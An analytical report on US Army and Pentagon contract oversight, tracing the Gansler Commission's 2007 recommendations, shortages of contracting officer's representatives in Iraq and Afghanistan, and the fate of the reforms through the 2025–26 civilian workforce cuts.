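| More contracting staff, with higher standing and better careers | 400 military and 1,000 civilian posts in the Army; 583 posts at DCMA to support the Army; ten additional generals or admirals |
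| A new organisation with clear responsibility | One Army Contracting Command; DCMA in charge of post-award management for deployed forces and for bases |
| Training and tools | Trained CORs before any deployment; contracting in military exercises and leadership courses; sample contracts and statements of work |
| Changes in law, regulation and policy | Better benefits for deployed civilians; more flexible funds; waivers of some purchasing laws; an expeditionary contracting manual |

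The 1,400 new posts would have increased the Army's contracting staff by about a quarter, leaving it well short of the 10,000 people it had in 1990. This is a surprisingly modest increase for a panel that believed the workload had grown sevenfold. The commissioners said they had considered how the Air Force and the Marine Corps set their staffing numbers, but they published no calculation. They may have asked for as many people as the Army could recruit and train, or they may not have taken the sevenfold figure literally.

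The numbers also fall short of the Gansler Commission's own target that a fifth of the contracting staff be in uniform. Adding 400 uniformed staff to the existing 279 gives 679 out of about 7,200, or a little over 9 percent, while a fifth would have required more than 1,400. Elsewhere the commission allowed civilians who had agreed in advance to deploy to count towards the target. This makes the changes in tax and medical cover more important than they look, because without them the Army would have had few such volunteers.

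Five of the ten generals or admirals would serve in the Army and five in joint organisations, including a three-star officer who would head DCMA. The commission wanted Congress to reserve the Army's five posts for contracting, because it expected that the Army would otherwise use them for combat commands. It also proposed a separate promotion board, so that contracting officers would not always compete with officers from better-regarded careers.

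Under the plan, a two-star general would lead the Army Contracting Command, with a one-star general beneath him for expeditionary contracting and another for bases. Most contracting staff would still belong to the organisations they served, but the two-star general could direct those organisations to keep them trained and ready, and could call on them in an emergency. The Corps of Engineers and the medical commands would remain outside his control because their work was specialised. The new command would report to the Army Materiel Command, Salomon's old organisation.

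The commission went further with the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), proposing that it manage all contracts for deployed forces after they were signed, and contracts for ordinary services at domestic bases. It reasoned that an agency that supervised dining halls in peacetime would know how to do it in a war. Using a separate agency also means that nobody can pull its staff away to award the next urgent contract.

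This would have been difficult because DCMA's people mostly knew weapons factories. They would have had to learn about catering and maintenance, and somebody from the unit would still have had to watch the kitchen. The 583 posts were also only about 6 percent of DCMA's existing staff. The commission expected the services to hand over the people who already supervised base contracts, but it also complained that very few people were doing this work. It added that if DCMA did not take the job, the services would have to find the staff themselves.

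The commission recommended that every service train CORs before an operation, and that the Army regard all logistics officers and sergeants as potential CORs. It also wanted planning staffs in brigades, divisions and corps to include people who could turn what a commander wants into a usable statement of work. These proposals are among the commission's cheapest, and they most directly affect whether anyone recognises bad work.

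The manual was one of the few subjects on which the witnesses disagreed. Many officials told the commission that the existing rules already contained every exception a wartime buyer could need, and that better training would be enough. Scott agreed that the exceptions were there but thought only experts could find them. His 171 contracting officers averaged 3.8 years' experience, down from more than five when he arrived. He wanted something a contracting officer could use quickly, "a helmet card on steroids", and the commission agreed. A manual was a practical answer to the shortage of expertise, though it is most helpful in situations its writers have foreseen.

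The commission's most ambitious proposal dealt with divided authority over contracts. General David Petraeus, who commanded the forces in Iraq, had authority over only about half of the contracts performed there. The State Department, the US Agency for International Development and other bodies awarded the rest under their own rules. The commission wanted each future operation to have a single command, led by a senior officer with a State Department deputy, that would control all these contracts and a shared pool of money. The command would also ensure there were enough qualified CORs. Geren could not order any of this because it needed the agreement of departments outside his control.

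### Organisation and culture

Few of these ideas were entirely new. In June 2006 the American commander in Iraq, General George Casey, had asked the Pentagon for ten things, including clear lines of authority, a contracting rulebook for emergencies and tax relief for deployed civilians. More than a year later, the Gansler Commission found very little progress on them.

The commission's most sweeping claim was that no list of corrective actions would solve the problem unless the Army's organisation and culture changed. The commissioners repeatedly asked witnesses who in the Army was responsible for the state of contracting, and were repeatedly told that no general was. Responsibility was spread over many organisations. If no senior person is responsible for a problem, nobody defends the training budget, notices empty posts or loses their job when supervision fails. The commission pointed to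 20 years of laws and reorganisations that had not changed how the Army valued contracting work, and predicted that any new remedies would also be temporary.

The commission's argument about culture is a persuasive account of why earlier fixes had faded. It is harder to test, because the only sign of a changed culture the commission named was the presence of generals. The argument is also in some tension with the recommendations, since a new command and ten new senior posts are themselves a list of fixes. The Army could create all of them while its combat officers went on regarding contracting as shopping. The commission expected the chance of promotion to draw in able officers, which might well happen, but would take a decade or more.

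The commission wanted a special task force to produce a plan within 30 days, carry out the key recommendations within six months and complete the rest within a year. The commissioners would review progress every quarter.

The commission briefed Geren, Defense Secretary Robert Gates and the armed services committees of both houses before publishing, according to Government Executive's *Panel sets course for Army contracting overhaul* (2007). Geren accepted the findings at once and called them a "blunt and comprehensive assessment" (Boyce, *Army accepts Gansler Commission report on contracting; commits to action*, 2007). Senator Daniel Akaka, who chaired the Senate hearing, fully supported the recommendations. Thune was more cautious, asking his colleagues to "measure twice before cutting once" on proposals that reached beyond the Army's contracting staff. He also doubted that Congress had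 much appetite for creating more generals.

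## Contractor supervision in Iraq and Afghanistan after the report, 2008 to 2014

Auditors who went to Iraq and Afghanistan after 2007 kept finding the weaknesses that the Gansler Commission had described. The government did make some progress. The Army ordered its brigades to train contracting officer's representatives (CORs) before deploying, and by 2013 the contracting command for Afghanistan had construction experts whom CORs could consult. But nobody measured what share of contracts the government supervised properly, so it is hard to say whether supervision improved overall.

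Officials usually described the problem as a lack of "oversight personnel". The phrase covers three different shortages, and fixing one may not reduce the others.

| Shortage | What goes wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people | Nobody is at the site when it matters | More CORs, or fewer contracts for each |
| People untrained in contracts | The COR sees poor work but does not know that it breaches the contract, or whom to tell | Training in the COR's duties and in the particular contract |
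| People who do not know the work | The COR looks at a bad weld and sees nothing wrong | A welder or engineer, on the staff or on call |

### Counting the representatives

Congress created the Commission on Wartime Contracting in 2008 to examine the use of contractors in both wars. In its interim report of June 2009, the commission put the number of contractor employees at over 240,000. It found that Afghanistan had too few qualified contracting officer's representatives (CORs), that CORs there generally lacked training, and that both countries had too few logistics experts.

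The commission's final report, in August 2011, was harsher. According to GAO's summary, it found that poor planning and oversight by the government and poor performance by contractors had wasted resources, left missions unachieved and led to deaths. Because the finding combines the government's failures with the contractors', it does not show how much of this better supervision would have prevented.

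The most precise figures on CORs come from the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which supervised LOGCAP and some other large contracts. *Warfighter Support* (Solis, 2010), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2010, reports that in June 2009 DCMA needed 1,252 CORs in Iraq and had 985, or 79 percent. In Afghanistan it needed 576 and had 253, or 44 percent.

In October 2009 DCMA changed its requirement for CORs. It had required one for every service at every location, but now required one only where bad work could endanger health, life or safety, as with food or power generation. A quality assurance representative would check lower-risk services, such as recreation, once a quarter. The number of CORs required in Iraq fell from 1,100 to 580 in three months, and DCMA expected to reduce it further. The position in Afghanistan looked much better by January 2010, when DCMA reported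 that it had 88 percent of the CORs it required under the new policy.

Solis did not give the new requirement for Afghanistan. If it fell in the same proportion as Iraq's, 88 percent of it would be about 267 CORs, only 14 more than in June. The arrival of more troops may have raised the requirement, in which case the gain was larger.

DCMA's change was defensible, since a short-staffed agency should inspect generators before gyms. GAO had not yet evaluated how well the change worked. But the percentage can rise without any more inspectors, so it is a poor measure of progress.

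The ratio was worse at an Army unit in Kuwait that was moving equipment out of the region. It had 32 government staff to supervise more than 3,000 contractor employees, or nearly a hundred each. The Army Materiel Command had just asked for money to double one group of those contractors to about 800. In Afghanistan, officials at a contracting command told GAO in December 2009 that they were still too busy awarding contracts to supervise them.

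GAO found no Pentagon guideline on how many contractor supervisors a deployed location needed, so officials who complained of a shortage were mostly relying on experience. They were probably right that there were too few, but the size of the shortage depended on who set the requirement.

Commanders' priorities contributed to the shortage. Army officials told GAO that commanders, particularly in combat units, did not regard supervising contractors as a task for soldiers. Some commanders thought another organisation should do it. Frequent unit rotations also left some contracts without a COR, as they had in 2007.

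The United States also added to the work of supervision by encouraging its buyers to use Iraqi and Afghan firms, a policy meant to build up the local economies. Officials at the Joint Contracting Command-Iraq/Afghanistan (JCC-I/A) said these firms frequently needed more supervision because they had less experience and did not know American quality standards.

The Army's main response came in December 2009, when its Chief of Staff ordered deploying units to ask the units they were replacing how many CORs they would need. A brigade that could not find out had to train 80. A Marine force bound for Afghanistan trained about 100 and set up a small staff to help its units with contracts. Both measures put more people with some preparation in the field, but the Army's default of 80 was the same whether a brigade's contractors would be cooking or building.

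### Three representatives for a police-training contract

The State Department's contract for training the Iraqi police was severely understaffed. The department hired DynCorp International in 2004 to provide police advisers and to house, feed and protect them. By December 2009 it had committed more than $2.5 billion to the work.

The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR) audited the State Department's supervision of its DynCorp contract. *Long-standing Weaknesses in Department of State's Oversight of DynCorp Contract* (2010) reported that the department had three contracting officer's representatives (CORs) in Iraq in November 2009. The order then in force was worth $786 million, or $262 million per COR.

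These three CORs were supposed to check DynCorp's invoices, its control of government property, the leases it negotiated and the quality of its services. SIGIR found their checks inadequate in all four areas. The department planned to increase the number of CORs to 11. SIGIR agreed that three were too few but was not persuaded that the department needed 11, because the department had never specified what each one should do. Without clear duties, adding CORs might have done little to improve the checking.

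The department's own inspector general had warned in 2005 that staff numbers had not kept up with the workload. The department then approved 35 new posts, all in the United States. In October 2007 SIGIR suspended an audit of the contract, partly because the responsible bureau lacked the information to identify what DynCorp had provided or how the money had been spent. In April 2008 SIGIR credited the bureau with a concerted effort to improve, but less than two years later it again described the supervision as weak.

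Meanwhile, the bureau was going back through every invoice since 2004. In 2007, officials expected this to take 11 people three to five years, but the bureau never filled all 11 posts. High error rates and missing documents slowed the work, and the bureau kept receiving new invoices that the CORs had not checked properly either.

DynCorp had begun reviewing its own time cards. At a few locations, it found errors in 30 percent of them, and three-quarters of the errors were overpayments to individuals, according to Government Executive's *Audit faults State for failing to monitor Iraq contract* (2010). These locations may not be typical of the whole contract, but the review shows how much the government was relying on DynCorp to find its own mistakes.

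The State Department disputed SIGIR's statement that the whole $2.5 billion was vulnerable to waste and fraud. SIGIR stood by the statement, though the sum is the amount at risk, not an estimate of losses. A DynCorp spokesman told the Center for Public Integrity that the auditors had not looked at the company's performance, and that it was training Iraqi police. The objection is fair because a buyer who does not check the work may still get good work, though the buyer will have trouble proving that it was good.

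The department did better at screening police advisers, which SIGIR found helped to ensure that they met the contract's requirements. Officials could screen advisers by reading résumés and approving each candidate, but someone had to visit a warehouse in Iraq to check whether the generators were still there.

Supervision was harder because the Pentagon set the requirements and ran the training programme while the State Department managed the contract. The officials best placed to know whether the advisers were useful therefore had no direct authority over the company that supplied them.

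### GAO's findings in Afghanistan

GAO's 2012 report on Afghanistan is the most useful of these inquiries because its auditors examined the training, technical knowledge and number of CORs separately. They interviewed more than 150 commanders, contracting staff and CORs from over 30 organisations, took the Pentagon's online courses for CORs and attended a week-long course in Colorado. They chose units that were available during their visit and photographs that illustrated problems, so the report shows ways in which supervision failed but cannot be used to estimate how often it did.

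The required training covered the general duties of a COR but not how to write a statement of work, which CORs in Afghanistan routinely had to do. Some of them pasted in passages from old documents without adapting them. The training also did not cover working with Afghan companies, which some CORs had expected to be much like dealing with an American vendor.

Some contracting officer's representatives (CORs) did not realise that they had to make sure the contractor kept to the contract, so they never told the contracting officer about its failures. In February 2011, one unit was still waiting for some of the protective barriers it had ordered the previous May. Such a shortfall is easy to notice, but an untrained COR may not know to report it.

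Even the basic training was hard to get in the field. In his second *Warfighter Support* testimony (June 2010), Solis said that units were still deploying without having chosen their CORs. The people they then appointed had to train on arrival, and poor internet connections could make a two-hour online course take days. Some commanders did not know that they had to provide their contractors with housing, meals and protection until contract staff told them.

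GAO's examples of missing technical knowledge mostly involve construction. On one base the welds in the guard tower staircases had cracked, and the Army had to tear down and rebuild the stairs. The COR had not recognised the bad welding and had no expert to ask. Another COR accepted concrete-block walls in which the builders had left large holes when they removed the scaffolding. More visits by the same COR would probably not have helped in either case.

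Lack of technical knowledge also caused problems before work began. One COR wrote a statement of work for tents and floors but left out the power supply, because nobody in the unit knew what equipment the air conditioners, heaters and lights required. The unit could not use the tents until it bought power converters separately.

A dining hall meant for 1,000 people went unused for a year because of faults, including in its wiring and plumbing. The repairs cost $190,000 on top of the original contract. Officials blamed a shortage of supervisors who knew construction or could get help from someone who did.

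The shortage of people produced different mistakes. One COR had more than a dozen construction projects, several of them at the same stage at once, so he could not be present at each when the builders poured the foundations or installed the wiring. Foundations are hard to inspect once a building stands on them. At another base, a contractor built a $2.4 million compound of five buildings outside the perimeter fence instead of inside it, and nobody could use it. Officials attributed the error to the number of contracts its COR had to manage. Even one early visit by someone without engineering training might have been enough to catch it.

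GAO also met with a unit that had one COR for each of its dining halls, which were open 24 hours a day, so a COR who worked eight hours every day would have been present a third of the time.

GAO's three categories overlap in practice. For example, GAO discussed under training a shower block that the contractor had built without holes for the pipes or drain. A contracting officer's representative (COR) might have missed this because they were inexperienced with building, did not know the contract, or never visited the site. The photograph of the block does not show which. The cause matters when the Pentagon decides how to prevent similar failures, because a course in contract law would not help a COR who knows too little about construction.

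### Faulty wiring on bases in Iraq

A lack of technical knowledge could be fatal. In 2008 Staff Sergeant Ryan Maseth, a 24-year-old Green Beret, died from an electric shock while showering on a base in Iraq. Army investigators concluded that the water pump had overheated and its protective parts had failed, sending current through the metal pipes. Stars and Stripes' *Army continues criminal probes into Iraq electrocutions* (2009) reported that the pump was also improperly grounded. By then electrocution had killed 19 Americans in Iraq since 2003: 16 service members, two contractors and a State Department employee.

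The Department of Defense Inspector General reported on the deaths in July 2009. He found that both the contractor responsible for maintaining Maseth's building and military commanders had failed to ensure the safety of the people who used it. Basic safety measures could have prevented some of the 19 deaths, but faulty maintenance does not explain all of them because the circumstances differed.

Grounding gives stray current a safe path to the earth. An ungrounded pump delivers water normally until something else fails. A COR from Maseth's unit could have used that shower every morning and recorded the service as satisfactory. Finding the fault required someone who could test the wiring and recognize a safe installation.

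DCMA was one possible source of such a person. By 2010 its teams in the war zones had technical advisers in electrical engineering and other subjects. The agency had to bring them in because these subjects lay outside its normal business, and its ordinary quality assurance staff could not have done the job. The Army Corps of Engineers also had staff who knew construction. The maintenance company's own electricians were another option, but the government would then have depended on the company whose work it needed to check.

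In Afghanistan, LOGCAP staff later took the sensible precaution of refusing responsibility for maintaining some Afghan-built facilities until LOGCAP contractors had brought the wiring and plumbing up to code. People who understood wiring therefore inspected the facilities when one company took over from another. But this also meant paying twice for some of the work, and the companies that judged the wiring defective were paid to fix it.

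The Army's criminal investigators spent eleven months on Maseth's death. They found insufficient evidence to establish that any person or company was criminally culpable, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Completes Staff Sgt. Maseth Death Investigation* (2009).

### Contractors who help supervise contractors

The government hired outside experts when it could not find enough among its own people. In March 2009 DCMA asked for 57 subject matter experts in food, water, medical, fire and petroleum services. The Pentagon filled 40 of the posts, but by January 2010 only 19 of the experts had arrived in the war zones. DCMA had meanwhile asked for another 47 and did not know when it would get them. It planned to use contractors to fill part of the shortfall.

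The contracting command for Afghanistan later did the same for construction. By March 2013 it had 23 experts under contract, including 13 who advised on managing construction and 10 who checked it. They advised and trained CORs, and GAO accepted that this met its recommendation. Solis told the House in June 2010 that the Pentagon also made extensive use of contractors to help administer its contracts and grants in both countries.

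There is a good case for hiring contractors to inspect other contractors' work. A company can often recruit a qualified electrician faster than the government can create a post and persuade a civil servant to go to a war zone. An electrician from an independent firm is also a more useful inspector than an infantryman who does not understand wiring and has six other contracts to supervise.

A firm that advises the Army on whether a builder's work is acceptable may have a conflict of interest. It may hope to win the repair contract if the work is rejected, or it may be the builder's partner on another project and want the work approved. It may also learn a competitor's prices. Its advice could still be honest, but an official who does not know the trade has little chance of telling. The usual safeguards bar the adviser from competing for related work and require it to disclose its other business,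 but both depend on the contracting officer noticing the conflict in time.

In an April 2010 report on these conflicts, GAO called for better management of the contractors who helped administer contracts. It also found that the Pentagon had no strategy for deciding the right mix of contractors and government staff. The Pentagon was therefore using contractors mainly to fill gaps, without having decided which knowledge it needed to keep.

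Federal law also allows only government employees to perform inherently governmental functions, which include using discretion or judgement to make decisions on the government's behalf. A hired engineer may report that a wall is unsafe, but the contracting officer decides whether to reject it. If the officer knows too little to assess the wall and always follows the engineer's advice, the officer's decision is mostly a formality.

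The limit was also easy to breach. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Contingency Contracting: A Framework for Reform* (2012) reviewed 38 of the office's reports from the previous two years. Seven described failures to keep contractors out of work they should not have been doing. The problems included contractors performing inherently governmental functions, possible conflicts of interest, and officials who might have been treating a contractor's employees as their own staff.

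The Pentagon also worked around the shortage by changing its rules to let foreign nationals serve as CORs on contracts for the Afghan security forces. An Afghan engineer might know more about local building than an American soldier and could stay in the job longer. But the command had issued no guidance on training, language or liability, and the Inspector General doubted that the command could hold these CORs to account.

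### The Inspector General's 38 reports

Inadequate supervision was the most common problem in the Inspector General's 2012 summary, appearing in 24 of the 38 reports (63 percent). This share can't be applied to all contracts, because auditors began these inquiries when managers or Congress requested them or the law required them, and so probably looked disproportionately at contracts already in trouble.

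The individual cases are more informative than the total, and several involve people better qualified than the average COR. A Navy contracting officer responsible for engineering work in Bahrain had prepared no surveillance plan, had appointed no on-site COR, and did not know that arranging supervision was his job. In Orlando, DCMA inspectors chose protective vest components for testing by pointing at different stacks and grabbing from them. They thought this made the sample random, but it did not, so the Army could not rely on the tests to judge a whole batch.

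The Orlando inspectors worked full-time for the Pentagon's specialist agency, far from any war. They may have known a great deal about vests, but they did not know a piece of elementary statistics that inspectors need.

Staffing was again a problem on a contract to train the Afghan Border Police. The Pentagon set up the office to manage the contract only 19 days before the award, and some staff were not yet in place when the work started.

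Sometimes nobody had arranged for supervision. The Marine Corps bought $815.4 million of instruction and technical support for its mine-resistant vehicles under contracts written for producing the vehicles. These contracts had no plan for checking the services and no designated CORs. Officials relied on the companies to monitor their own people, or waited for units to complain. JCC-I/A had handled its low-risk contracts the same way in 2007, but the Marine Corps did so for a large purchase.

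The Inspector General's previous summary, of May 2010, covered 34 reports and also listed supervision among its problems. The two summaries cannot establish a trend, because the auditors examined different contracts each time. By August 2012 the Pentagon had closed 263 of the 311 recommendations in the later set, but closing a recommendation did not always mean solving the problem. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's 2012 recommendation to improve COR training for Afghanistan and later closed it, but GAO recorded it as not implemented, and the courses still had little or nothing on writing a statement of work.

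Supervision also had to keep pace with Pentagon spending on contracts carried out mainly in Afghanistan, which rose from $11 billion in fiscal year 2010 to $16 billion in 2011. The 2011 spending covered more than 24,600 contracts and orders, and GAO could not tell from the available data how many of them needed a COR. GAO asked for a standard on how many contracts one COR could handle, given their complexity. In 2015, the Pentagon responded by leaving the number to the contracting officer's judgement.

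## What was reformed, and what lasted, 2008 to 2026

The Army and Congress adopted many of the Gansler Commission's proposals within two years. The Army created a single contracting command, Congress added ten posts for generals and admirals, and a new fund paid for more staff. Some of this lasted, but the Army closed its expeditionary contracting command in 2017. The Pentagon never gave the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) the larger role the commission wanted, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut its civilian workforce by about a tenth.

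### The contracting command

Secretary of the Army Pete Geren approved the single command after the commission reported, according to Defense Media Network. The command began work provisionally in early 2008 and became permanent that October, as part of the Army Materiel Command. Two smaller commands reported to it: the Expeditionary Contracting Command, which bought for deployed forces, and the Mission and Installation Contracting Command, which bought for bases. This structure was very close to the commission's design.

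The Army's expeditionary contracting force started small. Jeffrey Parsons, the civilian who first ran the new command, told a House hearing in April 2008 that two years earlier the Army had had no defined structure for this work. It was now filling four contracting brigades, six battalions and 121 four-person teams, and it planned to add three brigades, five battalions and 51 teams. Each of the four brigades had only 19 people, as Representative Duncan Hunter, the committee's senior Republican, pointed out, while a combat brigade has several thousand.

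Hunter's committee had voted in 2005 for a corps of wartime contracting staff under a senior officer, much like what the commission later proposed. He complained that the Pentagon had opposed it, and Congress had settled for a joint policy instead.

The Army discontinued the Expeditionary Contracting Command on 1 October 2017. Major General James Simpson, who led the parent command, said in the Army's *Expeditionary Contracting Command Cases Colors* that "expeditionary contracting isn't going away". The closure was mostly a formality, because the Army had already merged the command's headquarters with the parent command's in October 2014, when it ordered cuts in headquarters staff. The expeditionary command's last general became a deputy commander of the parent command, in charge of contracting overseas.

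Simpson had a point, since the soldiers who do the buying belong to the brigades, not the headquarters. But the Army was cutting those units too. It dissolved one of the brigades attached to the command for bases, leaving that command with two, according to the U.S. Army's *412th CSB cases its colors for inactivation*. A battalion in Maryland lasted only about four years. The Army had created it in 2013, partly to train soldiers for contracting abroad, according to the U.S. Army's *926th Contracting Battalion cases its colors at Inactivation Ceremony*.

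Some shrinkage was reasonable once the large deployments had ended. But Hunter had warned about it in 2008, when he said that the country learns to buy quickly in every war and then lets the ability decline.

The parent command still exists. In April 2026 its representative joined the Army's other heads of contracting at a Pentagon meeting on artificial intelligence and workforce changes, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Contracting Enterprise Leaders Chart the Way Forward*.

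### Ten posts for generals and admirals

Congress created the posts in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2009, five in the Army and five in joint organisations. When Gansler reviewed progress for the Commission on Wartime Contracting in September 2010, he welcomed the posts but said he had wanted them reserved for contracting. Congress had assigned them to acquisition in general, so the services could later give them to officers who managed weapons programmes.

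By then four of the five joint posts were filled, but only two of the Army's five were. Those two officers led the expeditionary and base commands, while the contracting command above them still lacked its two-star general. Gansler linked the Army's slow recruiting to the unfilled posts. He said the civilians who led Army contracting were doing an exemplary job but were not included when officers made decisions about missions.

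One case is evidence against his view, at least in the short run. In 2010 an Army general, Camille Nichols, headed the contracting command for the two wars, the first officer from her service to do so. Yet the Army filled only 80 percent of its posts there, even after the number it had to fill was reduced, while the Air Force and the Navy filled all of theirs. The Army did not have enough trained people for Nichols to deploy. Still, three years was a short time to judge a reform meant to attract young officers to a career in contracting.

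The military later came closer to filling the senior posts as the commission had wanted. A two-star general led the contracting command by 2017. A brigadier general was still running the command for bases in March 2026, according to *MICC leaders highlight contracting transformation at AUSA Global Force Symposium*, from DVIDS, the military's media service. The commission had also wanted a three-star officer to head DCMA, which then had a civilian director. In September 2026, DVIDS identified Navy Vice Admiral Stephen Tedford, a three-star officer, as DCMA's director.

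The Army may now be moving the other way. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Army's November 2025 reorganisation called for fewer general officers at the top rank.

### Paying for more staff

Congress set up the Defense Acquisition Workforce Development Fund in the authorization act for fiscal year 2008, to recruit, train and keep acquisition staff. Under the original formula, which Congress later changed, the military services and defence agencies paid in a small, rising percentage of what they spent on services contracts. This was a sensible way to correct the mistake of the 1990s, because a service that outsourced more of its work would automatically contribute more towards the people who managed the contracts.

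At the April 2008 hearing, the committee's chairman, Ike Skelton, accepted that Congress had pushed the Pentagon into cutting too many people, but Hunter did not think it needed more. He recalled a workforce of more than 300,000 "shoppers" in the mid-1990s, twice the size of the Marine Corps, and thought half as many was plenty. He argued that the bribery cases in the war zone involved dishonest officers and that hiring more people would not make anyone honest.

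Gansler replied that weak monitoring after the contracts were signed had contributed to the fraud. Hunter's count also included everyone who bought weapons in peacetime, and a surplus of staff in those offices would not have helped a unit in Kuwait that had no one to oversee its catering contractor.

The Pentagon's acquisition workforce grew, as the fund's supporters had wanted. GAO counted about 126,000 people in September 2008 and about 153,000 in March 2015, an increase of 21 percent. The total includes engineers and programme managers, so it does not show how many of the new staff supervised contracts. It also cannot be compared with the totals from the 1990s, which used a broader definition.

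The Army told the Commission on Wartime Contracting in April 2010 that it would add 1,650 contracting posts over five years, more than the 1,400 the Gansler Commission had asked for. Gansler complained about the pace, which he thought made it look as if the Army did not much value acquisition.

The government rejected a proposal to make pay tax-free for civilians deployed to war zones, as it was for soldiers. The Pentagon drafted the change, but the White House budget office would not send it to Congress. Budget officials said that the Pentagon had not shown that civilians needed another incentive, that the Treasury would lose revenue, and that a defence bill was the wrong place to amend the tax code. The first objection was fair in principle, although the Army's empty posts were some evidence that another incentive was needed.

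Deployed civilians got a higher limit on their total pay instead. Gansler welcomed this, but some volunteers still could not be sure of returning to their old jobs, and their offices often could not hire replacements. The Pentagon had also started a programme to recruit civilians for deployment, but it had filled only one position when Gansler last heard about it.

Gansler was more hopeful about Congress. In an interview reported in Lee's *DoD reforms parallel Gansler Commission findings*, he said it was "beginning to see the light" on contracting staff. The later growth did not restore what the government had lost. Procurement law scholars Tillipman and Schooner describe the federal acquisition workforce as smaller and more junior than it was a generation ago. It awarded about $755 billion in contracts in fiscal year 2024.

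### Who manages contracts after signing

The Pentagon substantially changed the commission's proposal for DCMA. The commission had wanted the agency to manage every contract for deployed forces after signing, with 583 more staff. In June 2008 the Pentagon reported to Congress that the Army would instead take over contract administration in war zones in 2012.

The Army then found that it lacked the staff and postponed the takeover until 2015. DCMA kept doing the work, and Gansler objected that this strained the agency's own mission. His position had shifted somewhat, since in 2007 he had wanted DCMA to do this work permanently. He presumably cared less about which organisation did the work than about whether it had enough staff.

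In 2026 contracting officers still decide case by case whether to delegate post-award work to DCMA, which is broadly the arrangement the commission wanted to replace. The Army has a contracting command that can deploy staff to war zones, but no specialist agency takes over every contract once it is signed.

DCMA itself has not grown. It had 9,899 civilians when the commission reported and 9,471 in September 2025. According to DCMA, its managers had expected tight budgets to reduce the number to about 9,000 by the end of the decade through normal departures. In January, DCMA (2026) announced that one of its commands has 3,500 employees for more than 59,000 contracts. That is about 17 contracts per employee, though many of them probably need little attention.

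### Training the contracting officer's representatives

The commission's call for trained contracting officer's representatives (CORs) had more success. After an Army order in December 2009, brigades trained CORs before deploying. In 2010 Gansler gave the department credit for this but remained worried about turnover. When combat units left Iraq, the soldiers who knew the work went with them, though the contracts continued. He suggested using reservists for some continuity.

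In 2015 the Pentagon issued a department-wide certification standard for CORs. It has three grades, ranging from simple fixed-price contracts to work that requires specialised training or a higher qualification. The top grade was a useful advance because it made knowledge of the work a separate requirement. For most contracts, though, certification mainly covers the COR's duties, and a certified COR may still know nothing about wiring. GAO's complaints about course content and the number of contracts per COR led to little change.

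### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Department of Defense employed 793,155 civilians in January 2025 and 714,780 a year later, a fall of 9.9 percent, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). Another GAO count, reported by DefenseScoop (2026), shows a fall of 10.7 percent. The counts differ in their dates and in which employees they include.

The department relied mainly on people choosing to leave. It ran two deferred resignation programmes, under which employees agreed to resign by a set date and generally stopped working but received full pay until then. By the end of 2025, 46,229 people had left this way, and another 6,650 had retired early. A hiring freeze prevented managers from replacing most of them. The department hired about 33,800 civilians that year, about 59,500 fewer than usual.

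The process was hurried. Employees applied to the first programme by replying to an email with the word "Resign", and about 550 people in the Army later said they had never meant to apply. The Navy and the Air Force understood that they had to abolish one post for every application, including those they refused, while other organisations counted only the applications they approved.

Managers could try to keep essential staff, but the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, had directed that exemptions be rare. The Defense Contract Audit Agency had obtained an exemption for its auditors from the first programme but did not ask for one from the second, because auditors made up so much of its workforce that the exemption would not have been rare.

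The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) asked repeatedly between March and August 2025 for permission to hire auditors. In August it asked to hire 40, warning that disrupted audits could lead to financial losses and contractors breaking the rules. It received some exemptions from the hiring freeze. According to Federal News Network's *DCAA to close additional offices amid agency reorganization* (2026), the agency has also closed 40 small offices and plans to close six more in fiscal year 2026, which it says is meant to improve efficiency.

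The overall total includes nurses and shipyard workers as well as contracting officers, so it does not measure how much supervision the department lost. DCMA's figure of 9,471 is more relevant but probably out of date. It is from the start of September 2025, and the whole department lost more than 40,000 civilians over the following month, as the first wave of resignations took effect.

The Army's acquisition workforce fell from a little over 33,000 people in April 2025 to about 29,000 a year later. In *Rebuilding the Army Acquisition Workforce for Speed, Agility and Results* (Harrison 2026), Ronald Richardson, the Army official responsible for acquisition careers, puts the reduction at 10 percent, slightly less than those totals imply, and regards it as a goal achieved. But he acknowledges that it left some areas critically short of talent while others kept more people than they needed.

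Many senior experts and early-career staff left the Army at the same time. Richardson compares the resulting gap in experience to a bathtub, and worries about who will train and lead the next generation. The Army now plans to retrain people and move them where it needs them. In the 1990s, too, the Pentagon let employees choose whether to leave and found out afterwards which skills it had lost.

The Space Force lost nearly 14 percent of its civilians, about 780 people. By January 2026 its shortage of contracting officers was holding up programmes that already had money, according to ISS Tracker's *Space Forces acquisition arm races to rebuild contracting workforce after civilian cuts* (2026). The Air Force also lost experienced people. One official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that many of them were due to retire anyway, though the offer had probably persuaded more to go (*Major Acquisition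 Programs Have Lost ‘Substantial’ Talent, Leaders Say*).

GAO interviewed officials from 12 parts of the department between June and September 2025. Eight reported measurable benefits from the cuts, such as better-organised offices, and nine reported problems, such as lost knowledge. These were early impressions, and GAO did not try to weigh the benefits against the problems.

### The case for a smaller workforce

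Hegseth defends the changes mainly as a way to buy faster. Announcing a new acquisition system in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). In other words, the department would accept more mistakes in buying so that troops would not fight without equipment they needed. Soldiers waiting for armour in Iraq would have understood the argument, and Hunter made a similar one in 2008.

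The new system also puts one official, called a portfolio acquisition executive, in charge of each group of products. The Army has six. Each is responsible for requirements, contracting, testing and upkeep in one area, according to the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*. This partly answers the Gansler Commission's complaint that nobody was responsible for contracting. But an executive who wants to deliver quickly now also has authority over the people who might find a reason to delay delivery.

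Officials also want to buy more commercial products. The Army now looks first for a product already on the market, then for one it can adapt, and develops its own only if neither will meet its needs. At a hearing in July 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard a call for a "commercial first approach" across the department.

Buying what is already sold commercially can reduce the need for staff. If thousands of companies already use the same laptop, the Army has less need to write a detailed specification or test every feature. This argument is much weaker for services. A caterer's good record with other customers is reassuring, but the Army cannot tell from it whether the cooks on one base cleaned the kitchen last night.

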